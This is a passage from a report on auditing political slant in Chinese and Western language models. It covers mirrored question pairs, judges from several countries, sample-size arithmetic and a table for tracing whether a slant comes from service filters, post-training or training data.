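A Chinese official could object that these audits treat the Western account of events as neutral and count any departure from it as bias. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues more generally that what one culture considers neutral may look biased to another, so developers can only approximate neutrality.

The objection has some force. Vals AI scored answers from an openly Western liberal-democratic standpoint, and Casademunt and colleagues took their facts from two American models. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty to pass. Models used as judges may not be neutral either. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) compared four models' rankings of countries with a stated reference ranking in seven topic areas. In at least six of the seven,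 every model placed the United States above its reference position and China below its own. That result depends on the reference ranking, which critics can dispute but can at least inspect.

One reply is that many of the disputed points are matters of documented fact. Whether soldiers shot civilians in Beijing in 1989 depends on evidence, not on the reader's culture. But choosing which facts to list is still a judgment. A list that includes the civilian deaths but not the soldiers' deaths would favour one side, even though every item on it is true.

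Mirrored questions avoid some of this difficulty because they apply the same standard to two countries. If a model's answers mention one government's killings and omit another's, the auditor can see the difference without a perfectly neutral answer to compare them with. But someone still has to choose the pairs. Frank matched Xinjiang with the American internment of people of Japanese descent during the Second World War, and Tibet with Western Sahara, and a critic could reject either comparison. The audit should also treat questions about events that embarrass the United States as sensitive in their own right, and pair them with their own mirrored questions, so that it can find a slant in either direction.

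A further safeguard is to use judges and raters from several countries. The newer *Model Audit* by Waight's team uses six judges, five from American companies and one from DeepSeek. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a comparison of two online encyclopedias, also included a Chinese judge. It gave its judges a written definition of neutrality with specific checks, such as whether an article stated contested claims as facts. The value surveys by Haslett and colleagues suggest that judges from two countries can still share a bias.

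In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray (2026) proposes asking the public instead, and defines a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from groups with opposing views, and similar approval from each. Stray tested the idea with 7,434 people, who gave 208,152 ratings. This works well for disputes about values, but less well where a state controls what one group knows. If one group has never read that troops fired on demonstrators, it may approve less of an answer that mentions the shooting than of one that leaves it out.

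### Chinese and Western models scoring the same news

In *Geopolitical Parallax*, Yavuz, Kabir and Özkan (2025) tested whether a model's origin affects how it scores news. They used twelve embedding models that they labelled Chinese and ten that they labelled Western. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers. For each model, they trained classifiers on these numbers to predict human ratings of 658 news articles, such as how subjective or fluent each article was. They then applied the classifiers to articles that another model had made up about Palestine, China and the United States.

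On the same Palestine articles, the Chinese group's average probability of "subjective" was 0.11 lower than the Western group's. That difference is enough to change the label on a borderline article, which might score 0.55 with the Western group and 0.44 with the Chinese group. The Chinese group gave slightly higher scores for novelty and descriptiveness.

Two automated scorers can disagree about the same text even if both were trained on the same human ratings. This is good evidence that an auditor should not rely on one family of models, but weaker evidence that politics caused the disagreement, because Yavuz and colleagues did not run the comparison on non-political articles. The Western group might also rate sports reports as more subjective. All the articles were in English, and two of the "Chinese" models came from Jina AI, a company founded in Berlin.

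Their other comparison is harder to interpret, because the Chinese group scored articles about the United States while the Western group scored articles about China. The Chinese group gave lower scores for fluency and overall quality, but the articles themselves may have differed in quality. An auditor can avoid both problems by having every judge score every answer, including the answers to the mirrored questions. If one judge is stricter about everything, the effect will largely cancel out when the auditor compares the two events.

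### A combined audit

An audit can use several of these designs together, so that one covers what another misses. With 40 mirrored pairs, there are 80 questions. Asking each one three times in both Chinese and English, with five models, produces 80 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 2,400 answers. The steps would be:

1. Write the pairs, the required facts and the terms that will count as substitution before collecting any answers. Invite reviewers with opposing political views to propose facts, and keep those with good evidence, whichever side they favour.
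2. Translate the questions, and have a second translator work independently on some of them. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that with only one set of translations, they could not separate the effect of a language from the effect of their wording.
3. Choose three Chinese open-weight models and two from elsewhere, all of similar size and age. Choose models whose developers also published the base version, meaning the model before post-training. Run them all without the developers' services.
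4. Ask every question in a new conversation and in random order, and save any written reasoning and error messages.
5. Score refusals and deflections first, then missing and false facts, then framing. Use judges from at least two countries, hide the models' names, and check that the judges will do the task. Frank found that some leading models refuse to classify answers about these subjects.
6. Have people label a sample of the answers, and use their labels to correct the judges' rates.
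7. Compare the two events in each pair, then the two languages, then the models.

Suppose a model asked in Chinese omits 60% of the required facts about Chinese events and 25% of those about the mirrored events. Asked in English, it omits 35% and 20%. The gap is 35 points in Chinese and 15 in English, so asking in Chinese adds 20 points to the gap. If non-Chinese models also have a gap of about 15 points in English, the facts about the Chinese events may just be harder to recall.

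The audit's results describe these five models, but five are too few to support general claims about origin. Even if origin made no difference, the three Chinese models would have the three largest gaps one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick three models out of five.

### How much the repeats and human labels add

Three answers to the same question are not three independent pieces of evidence. If a question is badly worded or concerns an unusually sensitive event, all three answers are likely to have the same problem. Statisticians account for this by estimating how many independent answers the data are worth:

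effective number = total answers ÷ (1 + (repeats − 1) × correlation)

Each model answers 40 questions about the sensitive events three times in each language, which gives 120 answers per language. If the correlation between repeats is 0.8, those answers provide as much information as 120 ÷ 2.6, or about 46, independent ones. Doubling the number of questions would raise this to 92, whereas doubling the repeats to six would add the same number of answers but raise it only to 48.

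In the *Model Audit*, grouping answers by question widened the margins of error by about 30%, the equivalent of losing about 40% of the data. Amayuelas and colleagues found that 88% of the variation in their scores was among passages by the same model on the same topic in the same language. This variation came from how they worded the requests and remained when they set the temperature to zero, so repeating identical wording would have missed most of it.

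Repeating the same prompt is still useful because it can reveal facts that a model gives only sometimes and help distinguish a fixed block from a refusal that varies.

The number of answers people should label depends mainly on what share of them are framed. Estimating a judge's recall to within about 10 percentage points requires about 96 framed answers (1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1²). If a fifth of the answers are framed, people need to label about 480, or 48 for each combination of model and language, using at most one of the three repeats of any question. With three people labeling each answer and two minutes per label, the work would take about 48 hours.

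The same sample gives a much rougher estimate of the judge's recall for the non-Chinese models. It would contain 192 of their answers, and if only a tenth were framed, the auditor would have about 19 framed answers to work with and a margin of error of about 22 points. Labelling extra answers from these models would therefore help more than labelling extra answers from the Chinese ones. The raters should also come from different political backgrounds, and the auditor should publish both the majority and the unanimous results, since the two can differ widely.

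### Finding the source of a slant

The 2,400 answers can show that a model is slanted, but finding out why requires more runs. The auditor can run some of the questions on the developer's own service and on the base version of the model. Picking these questions at random is better than using the ones with the largest gaps, because the largest gaps tend to shrink on a second test by chance alone.

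| Likely source | Pattern that points to it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Service filter | The official service blocks or replaces answers that the same model gives when the auditor runs it privately | The service may run a different version or add hidden instructions |
| Post-training | The base version has little or no slant and the released version has a clear one | The base version may have a slant that the test fails to bring out |
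| Training data | The base version already has the slant, and models from several countries shift the same way in the same language | The translations may differ in tone, or the models may adapt to the likely reader |

An auditor who has not run the model privately should draw conclusions only about the behaviour users encounter. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), a study of four American and three Chinese models, limits its conclusions in this way because companies may add hidden instructions and filters.

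Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 is the clearest example of the post-training pattern. Bladon and Bent scored its base version at −0.15 in English, close to neutral, and its released version at +2.91. They acknowledge that base models might have preferences that a forced choice between two countries does not reveal. A published "base" version may also have had some post-training. Bladon and Bent suspect this of GLM 4, whose base version behaved very differently from the other six.

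Their results also hint at the training-data pattern. All seven base models favoured China slightly more in Chinese than in English, including the American and French ones. But the Chinese versions of the scenarios imitated the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, so the wording could have caused the shift. Repeating the test with plainer Chinese would help settle this.

The slant in an answer can have more than one source. A model might learn an official phrase from its training data, use it more often after post-training, and run on a service that blocks the few answers that contradict it. The auditor should therefore estimate how much the slant changes at each stage.
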